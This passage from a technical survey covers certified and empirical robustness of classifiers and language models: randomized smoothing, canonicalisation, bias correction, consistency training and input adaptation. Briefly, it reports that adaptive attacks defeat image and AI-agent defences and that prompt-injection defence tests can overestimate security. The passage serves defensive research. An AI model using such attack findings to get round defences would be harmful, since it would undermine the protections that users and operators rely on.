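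Salman and colleagues got better certificates when they trained the denoiser both to make the cleaned image look like the original and to preserve the classifier's label for the clean image than when they trained it only for resemblance. Training it to preserve the label requires the classifier's gradients, which a black-box service doesn't provide, so they used openly available classifiers as stand-ins for black-box models.

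The denoiser raised an ordinary ResNet-50's certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 from 4% to 31% with only black-box access to the network, and to 33% with access to its gradients. A network trained on noisy images reached 52% in the same comparison. The black-box version classified 56% of unaltered images correctly.

Salman and colleagues also applied the method to four commercial image-recognition services, from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai. They certified predictions for 100 photographs on each service, and denoising beat plain smoothing on all four. To limit the cost, they used only 100 noisy copies per photograph, with σ = 0.25; using 100,000 copies would have taken ten million queries per service. With 100 copies and a 0.1% error probability, even a unanimous vote would certify a radius of no more than about 0.38.

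### Rotations, brightness and similar changes

Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes most of its pixel values, and the total change is far larger than any radius that pixel noise can certify. But an attacker who can only rotate the image chooses only one number, the angle. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) bases its certificates on such numbers.

Brightness is a simple case because if an attacker adds a to every pixel value and the user then adds a random b, the total change is a + b. The attack only shifts the distribution of brightness levels over which the ensemble votes, so the earlier proof applies to a single number instead of 150,528 pixel values. For example, if random brightness changes with a standard deviation of 0.3 leave the top class with 90% of the votes, no brightness change smaller than 0.3 × 1.28 = 0.38 can alter the ensemble's prediction.

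Rotation is harder because a computer has to estimate new pixel values from neighbouring ones, so two turns of 15 degrees don't give exactly the same image as one turn of 30. Li, Rimanic and colleagues rotate the image to many closely spaced angles and use ordinary Gaussian noise to certify each result against small pixel changes. They then calculate how much the image can differ between neighbouring angles. If that difference is always smaller than the certified radius, the certificate covers every angle in the range.

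The table shows results on 500 ImageNet photographs. The last two columns give accuracy under attacks that search for the most harmful setting.

| Permitted change | Certified accuracy (%) | Smoothed model, attacked (%) | Ordinary model, attacked (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness, up to 40% | 70.0 | 70.4 | 18.4 |
| Brightness and contrast, up to 40% each | 61.4 | 68.4 | 0.0 |
| Gaussian blur | 51.6 | 52.6 | 8.2 |
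| Shift of up to 100 pixels | 50.0 | 69.2 | 46.2 |
| Rotation, up to 30 degrees either way | 30.4 | 37.8 | 37.0 |
| Change of size, up to 30% | 26.4 | 36.4 | 49.8 |

For brightness, contrast and blur, the smoothed models were far more robust, and the certificates were close to the measured results. For rotation, smoothing barely improved accuracy under attack, and for changes of size it left accuracy 13 points below that of the ordinary model, which has no certificate. The pixel noise used for the rotation and size certificates probably explains much of the loss. All the smoothed models also needed extra training, so these figures don't apply to an unchanged black-box classifier.

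### Word substitutions and paraphrases

A certificate is possible for text if the attacker can only swap words for synonyms from a fixed table, even though text has no natural equivalent of adding a little Gaussian noise. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) gives each word a list of possible replacements, usually larger than its list of synonyms. It makes many versions of the text by replacing every word with a random one from its list, then classifies each version and takes a vote.

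If the attacker swaps a word for a synonym, the ensemble draws from the synonym's list instead. The vote can change only to the extent that the two lists differ. Let qᵢ be the smallest share of word i's list that also appears in the list of any of its synonyms, with lists of equal length. The probability of any class can then change by at most

Q = 1 − q₁q₂…q_L,

where L is the number of words. The prediction is safe if the top class leads the next one by more than 2Q.

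Suppose the lists differ for only three words in a review, and for each of those words they overlap by 95%. Then Q = 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14, and a lead of more than 0.29 is enough. With ten such words, Q is 0.40 and the lead must exceed 0.80. The method can still cover long texts because many words have the same list as all their synonyms, so swapping them has no effect on the vote.

An attack based on word substitutions lowered the accuracy of an ordinary BERT model on film reviews from 91% to 20.1%. With smoothing, Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% accuracy against every combination of substitutions in their table. Amazon reviews were much harder, and a smaller network reached a certified accuracy of only 24.9% on them. Longer lists of replacement words overlap more, but the words in them are less suitable. On film reviews, that smaller network's certified accuracy rose from 65.6% with lists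 of up to 20 words to 81.2% with 100, then fell to 65.1% with 1,000. Less suitable replacements can make the classifier less accurate, but they don't invalidate the certificate, which depends only on how much the lists overlap.

Free paraphrase has no comparable certificate because nobody can calculate this overlap. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) describes the general form of the argument, which needs a known distribution of random changes and a way to bound the distance between two such distributions. For a paraphraser, let D be the most that the probability of any set of paraphrases changes when the attacker's text replaces the original. Each answer's share of the votes can change by at most D, so a lead of more than 2D would be safe.

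But the user would have to bound D for every text the attacker might write. For long texts, D is probably close to 1, since two different starting texts seldom lead to exactly the same paraphrases, which would make the bound useless. It is also unclear which attacks should be permitted. If a paraphrase drops a condition, a different answer may be correct, and certifying that the answer stays the same would be undesirable.

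A user could restrict the attacker to a finite list of approved paraphrases and check them all. That would protect a system that accepts only those wordings, but not one that accepts whatever people type.

### Certified and empirical robustness in 2025 and 2026

Recent certificates are stronger, but they still cover only small or narrowly defined changes. Standard smoothing uses one noise level for every image, although low noise is better for certifying small changes and high noise is better for large ones. If the level is chosen separately for each image, an attacker's change might also alter that choice. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) therefore uses one smoothed model to choose the noise level and another to classify the image, and takes the smaller of their two certified radii. It reports relative gains in certified accuracy of about 16% to 20% over earlier adaptive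 methods on CIFAR-10 at radii from 0.5 to 1, as well as better results on ImageNet. The second vote adds about 60% to the computation.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid the need for a vote by building a network whose output can never change by more than its input does. If a two-class model of this kind decides by the sign of its output, an output of 0.8 can't change sign unless the image changes by at least 0.8. This certificate has no sampling error. Hu and colleagues scaled such networks to between one and two billion parameters, and raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1 by up to 8% over earlier networks of this kind. The network has to have this structure from the start, so the method can't protect an existing black-box model.

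*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to a system that uses a language model, adding noise to numerical measurements of network traffic. Robustness in its attack tests exceeded certified accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. Part of that gap arises because the attack tests include only cases the model initially got right, while certified accuracy also counts errors and abstentions as failures.

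Defences without certificates often fail when the attacker knows about them. *DRIFT* (2025) found that image classifiers defended by JPEG compression or a well-known set of random transformations had almost no accuracy under such attacks, though it reports strong results for its own defence. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences for AI agents on 60 web-shop pages that an attacker had altered. When the attacker knew about the defence, accuracy fell from 40.0% to 8.3% with JPEG compression and from 39.6% to 12.1% with added random noise.

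Some new defences still depend on randomness. *MOAT* (2026), which protects image models from inputs designed to make them run slowly, resizes images at random and rounds their pixel values to make attacks harder to compute. This may hinder attackers, but the defences that failed in 2018 used similar obstacles.

The problem extends to text. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that many published tests of defences for language models use attacks that don't adapt to the defence, and so can overestimate security. Even if a vote over paraphrases is steady in ordinary use, it needs to be tested against attacks that adapt to it before anyone relies on it against an attacker.

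## Other ways to make a model invariant, and their costs

An ensemble needs several queries per question. Four other approaches need only about one, but most require more access to the model or give a weaker kind of invariance. The table assumes the model decodes without randomness.

| Method | Access needed | Queries per question | Invariance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ensemble over a whole group | Answers | One per rewrite | Exact |
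| Ensemble over k sampled rewrites | Answers | k | Approximate |
| Canonicalisation | Answers | 1 | Exact, if all versions share one standard form |
| One-off bias correction | Probabilities | Slightly more than 1 | Exact only if the bias is the same on every question |
| Training on rewrites | Weights or a fine-tuning service | 1 | Approximate |
| Input adaptation | Probabilities | 1 | Not guaranteed |

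### Converting every input to a standard form

*Canonicalisation* converts all versions of an input to one standard form and queries the model on that form alone. For example, a program could sort the options of a multiple-choice question alphabetically. All 24 orderings of four options then produce the same prompt, so the original order can't affect the answer.

The model can still be wrong on the standard form. In alphabetical order, the options of the radiator question are electrical, heat, light and solar. Phi-3-mini answered the question in this order, as one of the four rotations, and chose A, electrical. Canonicalisation would therefore have made it wrong for every ordering, whereas averaging its probabilities over the rotations gives the right answer.

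Canonicalisation works better when the user knows which form the model handles best. But no program can compute a standard wording for every paraphrase, and a language model used to standardise the wording may produce different wordings for different paraphrases.

A small change to the input can also cause a large change in the standard form. If the radiator question uses "thermal energy" instead of "heat", the correct option moves from second place to last.

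Sverdlov, Hordan and colleagues (2026), in *When and How to Canonize*, show how such jumps can make learning harder. They bound the gap between a model's error on its training examples and its error on new inputs. The bound depends on a *covering number*, which is how many balls of radius ε it takes to cover all the inputs that the model has to distinguish. An ordinary model has to distinguish all inputs, a canonicalised model only the standard forms, and an averaged model only the orbits. For a finite group G,

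N(orbits) ≤ N(standard forms) ≤ N(all inputs) ≤ |G| × N(orbits).

The bound for canonicalisation therefore lies between the bounds for averaging and doing nothing, and with a small group all three bounds are close. Canonicalisation matches averaging if the distance between two standard forms always equals the smallest distance between any versions of the two inputs. Sorting a list of numbers has this property.

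Sorting points in a plane by their first coordinate can make a model's input jump when a point moves only slightly. If the points are (0.50, 0.1) and (0.51, 0.9), moving the first 0.02 to the right reverses their order, so the second coordinates reach the model as 0.9, 0.1 instead of 0.1, 0.9. Earlier work proved that every rule for ordering points in two or more dimensions has jumps like this.

Some rules are much better than others, though. For n points in a d-dimensional unit cube, Sverdlov and colleagues prove that sorting by the first coordinate gives a covering number of at least (1/(2ε))^((d−1)n+1) when 1/(2ε) is a whole number of at least 2. For 20 points in a square and ε = 0.25, that is more than two million balls, while the orbits need at most 1,771. The covering number grows exponentially with the number of points under this sorting rule, but only polynomially if the program orders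 the points along a Hilbert curve, a winding path whose neighbouring points are also close together in space. Point Transformer V3, a leading model for 3D points, uses this ordering.

These results compare upper bounds, which may be loose, but Sverdlov and colleagues also report experiments in which averaging beat canonicalisation. The results apply to models that learn from the standard forms. With a fixed black-box model, how well canonicalisation works depends on how well the model already handles the standard form.

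A compromise is to choose the versions at random, but from a distribution that depends on the input. Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Probabilistic Symmetrization for Architecture Agnostic Equivariance*, train a small network to produce this distribution. For an invariant task, the combined output is the mean of f(g⁻¹x), with g drawn from a distribution p(g|x) that satisfies

p(hg|hx) = p(g|x)

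for every transformation h in the group. If a user submits hx instead of x, the network draws hg as often as it would have drawn g. The main model then receives (hg)⁻¹hx, which is just g⁻¹x, so it sees the same versions equally often and the mean doesn't change.

The network orders a graph's nodes by adding random noise to them, giving each a score and sorting by score. When two scores are nearly equal, both orders are likely, so a small change in the input changes their probabilities only slightly.

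A uniform distribution gives the ordinary orbit average. A learned distribution can favour versions that the model handles well, and the model's outputs on those versions may vary less, so a smaller sample may be enough. Only the full mean is exactly invariant, not the mean of a sample. Kim and colleagues train the small network together with the main model, which a black-box service doesn't allow. They report results competitive with those of purpose-built networks on graphs and motion data.

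### Estimating a bias once

If a model favours the same option letters on every question, a user can measure that preference once and correct for it. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) describes PriDe, a 2024 method by Zheng and colleagues that estimates the bias from a few reordered samples and removes it.

The reasoning behind this kind of correction is simple if the log probability of option o at position i has the form

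log p = s(o) + b(i) − c.

Here s(o) is how well the option fits the question, b(i) is the model's preference for the position, and c makes the probabilities add up to 1. The user can then proceed in three steps:

1. Ask a few questions in all K rotations of their K options, so that every option stands once at every position.
2. Average the log probabilities at each position. The s terms add the same amount to every average, so any differences between the averages come from b.
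3. Ask each remaining question once, subtract b(i) from the log probability at each position, and choose the option with the highest result.

None of these steps requires the correct answers. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.6 on a two-option question, and 0.857 after the options swap places. The odds of A against B are 1.5 and 6. Averaging their logarithms gives log 3, so the bias towards A multiplies its odds by three. If the model then gives A a probability of 0.7 on a new question, the odds are 2.33, and dividing by three gives 0.78. The corrected answer is B, with a probability of 0.56.

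For N questions with K options each, using m of them to estimate the bias, this takes Km + (N − m) queries. With 1,000 four-option questions and m = 50, that is 1,150 queries, compared with 4,000 for every rotation and 24,000 for every ordering.

The weakness is the assumption that b(i) is the same for every question. Ok and colleagues found that dividing out a model's average letter preference barely changed its flip rate. If the preference for A is a factor of two on one question and five on another, dividing by three corrects the first too much and the second too little. An ensemble over the orderings uses extra queries to address each question's own bias.

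Batch Calibration applies the same idea to classification without reordering anything. It averages the log probability of each class over a batch of inputs and subtracts that average from each prediction. This works if the classes are about equally common. But if 90% of a set of reviews are favourable, an accurate model correctly gives "favourable" a high average, and the subtraction removes it as if it were bias.

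### Training for consistency

A user who can retrain the model can try to train it to give the ensemble's answer. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) did this without using correct answers for training. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct answered each question under 4 to 15 prompt templates, and any answer it gave under more than half of them became the training target for all of them. Training also pulled the model's predictions under templates where it disagreed with the majority or was uncertain towards its predictions under the majority templates where it was most confident.

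The table shows the average changes on 11 classification datasets. Agreement is the probability that two templates lead to the same answer, and F1 is a score that balances missed cases against false alarms.

| Training | Agreement (points) | Mean F1 (points) | Standard deviation of F1 across templates (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority answer only | +11.7 | +8.4 | −3.1 |
| Majority answer and second part | +11.6 | +8.9 | −3.3 |
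| Pulling templates towards each other, without a vote | −0.4 | +1.4 | −0.5 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the majority answers. The benefit also carried over to new tasks. When Hejabi and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on another, F1 rose in 74 of 80 cases and agreement rose in 64.

When the majority answer is wrong, training on it makes a model more consistently wrong. Majority answers were least reliable on WiC, where the model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. After training, agreement on WiC rose from 85.0% to 87.0%, but F1 fell from 11.5 to 10.0.

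*RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) trained models, using correct answers, to check their own consistency. In training, the model was instructed to restate the question, paraphrase it, and verify that it would choose the same option for the paraphrase. Choi tested each question in three wordings and measured how much accuracy varied between them. The published score is a logarithm, which the table converts back into an average standard deviation.

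| Model and subject | Accuracy (%) | Standard deviation across wordings (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 78.1 → 79.8 | 22.0 → 16.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 73.8 → 68.5 | 26.4 → 20.1 |
| Mistral-7B, general knowledge | 69.7 → 73.5 | 15.8 → 13.8 |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 34.4 → 40.5 | 15.1 → 16.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 80.2 → 82.1 | 13.9 → 13.2 |
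| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 94.2 → 95.1 | 4.5 → 3.5 |

On mathematics, Llama became more consistent but less accurate, while Mistral became more accurate but less consistent. Llama's gains in consistency are probably exaggerated, because Choi kept only questions on which Llama-3.1-8B, before retraining, was reliable under some wordings and unreliable under others. Almost any retraining would have made it look more consistent on those questions.

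Sadrieh compared several training methods on four Llama and Qwen models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. He trained the models on 48 datasets, with several human-written templates for each, and tested them on 11 datasets of unfamiliar tasks. On average, a fixed ranking of the templates left 54% of the gap between an example's best and worst template unexplained. Searching for one best prompt would therefore leave much of the sensitivity in place.

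Templates also interfere with each other during training. For 57% of the weights in Llama 3.2-1B, at least two templates produced changes in opposite directions. Sadrieh's remedy, Prompt-TIES, discards the smallest changes, finds the direction with the larger total change for each weight, and averages only the changes in that direction. It roughly halved the variation between templates for the two small models, but somewhat reduced accuracy for Llama 3.2-1B. It had no such advantage for the two 8B models, which Sadrieh trained with LoRA.

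Shuffling all the templates into the training data gave the highest accuracy on three of the four models. A more elaborate method, which penalises differences between the model's predictions under different templates, did best on Llama 3.1-8B, but on both Qwen models it did worse than training on one template.

*Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026) explains why this penalty often fails. On the Llama models, it made predictions more alike across templates for the training tasks, but the advantage disappeared on new tasks. Mixing templates, with one per batch, worked better. It raised the score of Llama 3.2-1B under its worst template from 0.21 to 0.36, on a 0-to-1 measure of overlap with the correct answer. Training for five passes on a single template didn't achieve the same improvement, so the variety of templates mattered, as it did for the robot model trained on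 paraphrases.

None of these methods came close to invariance. The gap between the best and worst templates remained as large as 40% to 57% of the models' average score. Most of the models were small, and all 11 test tasks were new to them, so training on the task the model will perform may work better.

### Adapting the input to a black-box model

A user who can't retrain a model can sometimes learn a change to the input that makes the model more accurate. BETA, a method from *Adapting in the Dark* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2026), does this for images by adding a 16-pixel-wide frame of adjustable pixel values to each one. The user sends the framed image to the black-box model once and also runs a small local model on it. BETA mixes the two predictions, with a weight of 0.4 on the local one, and adjusts the frame to make the mixture more certain. It calculates the adjustment through the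 local model, whose weights are available.

Making predictions more certain can also make them confidently wrong. BETA therefore ignores images for which the local model's predictions are very uncertain, and penalises frames that change the local model's predictions too much. Without these two safeguards, accuracy was lower than with no adaptation.

The table shows results for ViT-B/16, an image classifier, on ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of damage such as noise, blur and fog.

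| Method | Queries per image | Time per image (ms) | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original image | 1 | 45 | 55.5 |
| Average over altered copies | 64 | 1,800 | 55.6 |
| BETA | 1 | 48 | 62.6 |

The ensemble's average gain was tiny, but its effect varied widely with the kind of damage. It raised accuracy by 17 points on images with altered contrast and 13 points on one kind of blur, but lowered it on ten of the 15 kinds. BETA raised accuracy over that on the original images for all 15.

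Zhang and colleagues also tested BETA on a commercial service from Clarifai that charged $0.0032 per request. BETA gained 5.2 points on about 120 images for $0.40, while a method that estimates the adjustments from repeated queries cost over $100 for a similar gain.

BETA is an alternative to ensembling when the goal is accuracy on damaged images, but it doesn't make a model invariant. Two versions of one image can still get different answers, and because BETA keeps adjusting its frame of pixels, the same image may get a different answer later. Text has no direct equivalent of such a frame.

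### A direct comparison of methods

*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk et al., 2025) compared several of these approaches on 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The study varied only the format of the prompt, such as punctuation, spacing and capital letters, and tested eight open-weight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The baseline was an ordinary prompt with two worked examples. For each method, the study measured the *spread*, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst of ten formats.

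| Method | Models with a significantly smaller spread | Accuracy compared with the baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Batch Calibration | 6 of 8 | Higher |
| Ensemble averaging probabilities over formats | 4 of 8 | Lower |
| LoRA training on varied formats | 1 of 8 | Much higher |

The ensemble lost accuracy because one of its formats sometimes did badly and pulled down the average. Adding a consistency penalty to the LoRA training gave a larger spread and lower accuracy than training on varied formats alone.

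Ensembles did better on two much larger models. Because commercial models don't reliably provide probabilities, Seleznyov and colleagues took a majority vote over formats, on ten of the tasks. The average spread fell from 4.5 to 2.8 points for DeepSeek V3 and from 3.2 to 1.8 for GPT-4.1, while accuracy rose by 0.1 points for both. They attribute the better result to voting, because a single bad format affects a vote less than an average. This is plausible, but they changed the models as well as the rule for combining outputs, and the larger models were already less sensitive to format.

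To test a distribution shift, they removed examples until one class made up 90% of each task. Every method got worse, Batch Calibration most of all. Its average rank among the five methods, where 1 is best, went from 2.6 to 3.2, behind the ordinary prompt at 2.7. The ensemble's rank barely changed, from 3.5 to 3.3, and it was fourth both times. The ensemble makes no assumption about how common each class is, which probably explains why the imbalance affected it less than it affected Batch Calibration.

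Seleznyov and colleagues tested other shifts only on the LoRA models, so their comparison doesn't show how ensembles perform under them. For the LoRA models, new combinations of familiar formatting made little difference, but training on examples from a different source lowered accuracy below that of the ordinary prompt.

How the answer was read from the model also mattered. When Gemma 2 9B wrote its answer, its accuracy was 55%, with a standard deviation of 16 points across formats. Taking the option with the highest probability instead raised accuracy to 66% and cut the standard deviation to 1.5 points. For all eight models, the format affected written answers more than answers chosen by probability. A user who has access to the probabilities should therefore try this method before running an ensemble.

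### When training is cheaper than extra queries

Suppose each query costs c and an ensemble makes k queries per question. For N questions the ensemble costs kcN, while a retrained model costs T + cN, where T is the one-off cost of training. Training is cheaper once N exceeds

T / ((k − 1)c).

Sadrieh's training runs took six to ten hours, and those for the 8B models used four graphics processors. If each processor costs $3 an hour, a ten-hour run on four of them costs $120. The table shows how many questions it takes for training to become cheaper than a five-query ensemble. The higher query price is what Clarifai charged, and the lower one is an assumed price for short answers from a small model.

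| One-off cost | At $0.0032 per query | At $0.0001 per query |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $120 (one run) | 9,375 | 300,000 |
| $1,200 (ten runs to tune the settings) | 93,750 | 3,000,000 |

If another call writes the paraphrases for each question, k rises by one and training breaks even after fewer questions. Collecting training data and checking the retrained model raise T, and the user incurs T again after switching to a new model. The formula also assumes that the two methods work equally well, which only a test can show.

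### Testing before choosing

A user can test whether an ensemble is worthwhile on a sample of labelled inputs, written the way real users write them. The test has three parts:

1. **Measure the flip rate.** A low rate leaves an ensemble little room to change accuracy. With random decoding, the user should also repeat the original input to see how many changes come from chance alone.
2. **Compare single rewrites with the original.** If the rewrites are several points less accurate, averaging over them will probably do harm. Better rewrites, conversion to a form the model handles well, or training are then more promising.
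3. **Compare the ensemble with resampling at equal cost.** The count should include any calls that write or check the rewrites. If the model decodes without randomness, the comparison is with a single answer to the original.

The user should choose the rewrites, the number of queries and the voting rule using one part of the sample, and measure the result on another. Otherwise the best of several settings may look good by luck.

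Small samples can detect only large gains. Suppose two methods answer the same n questions, and exactly one of them is right on a fraction d of those questions. The standard error of the difference in their accuracy is then at most about √(d/n). With d = 10% and n = 400, that is 1.6 points, so a difference of less than about three points could be chance. Paraphrasing beat resampling by 0.9 points for Claude Haiku, and reliably detecting a gain that small would take several thousand questions.
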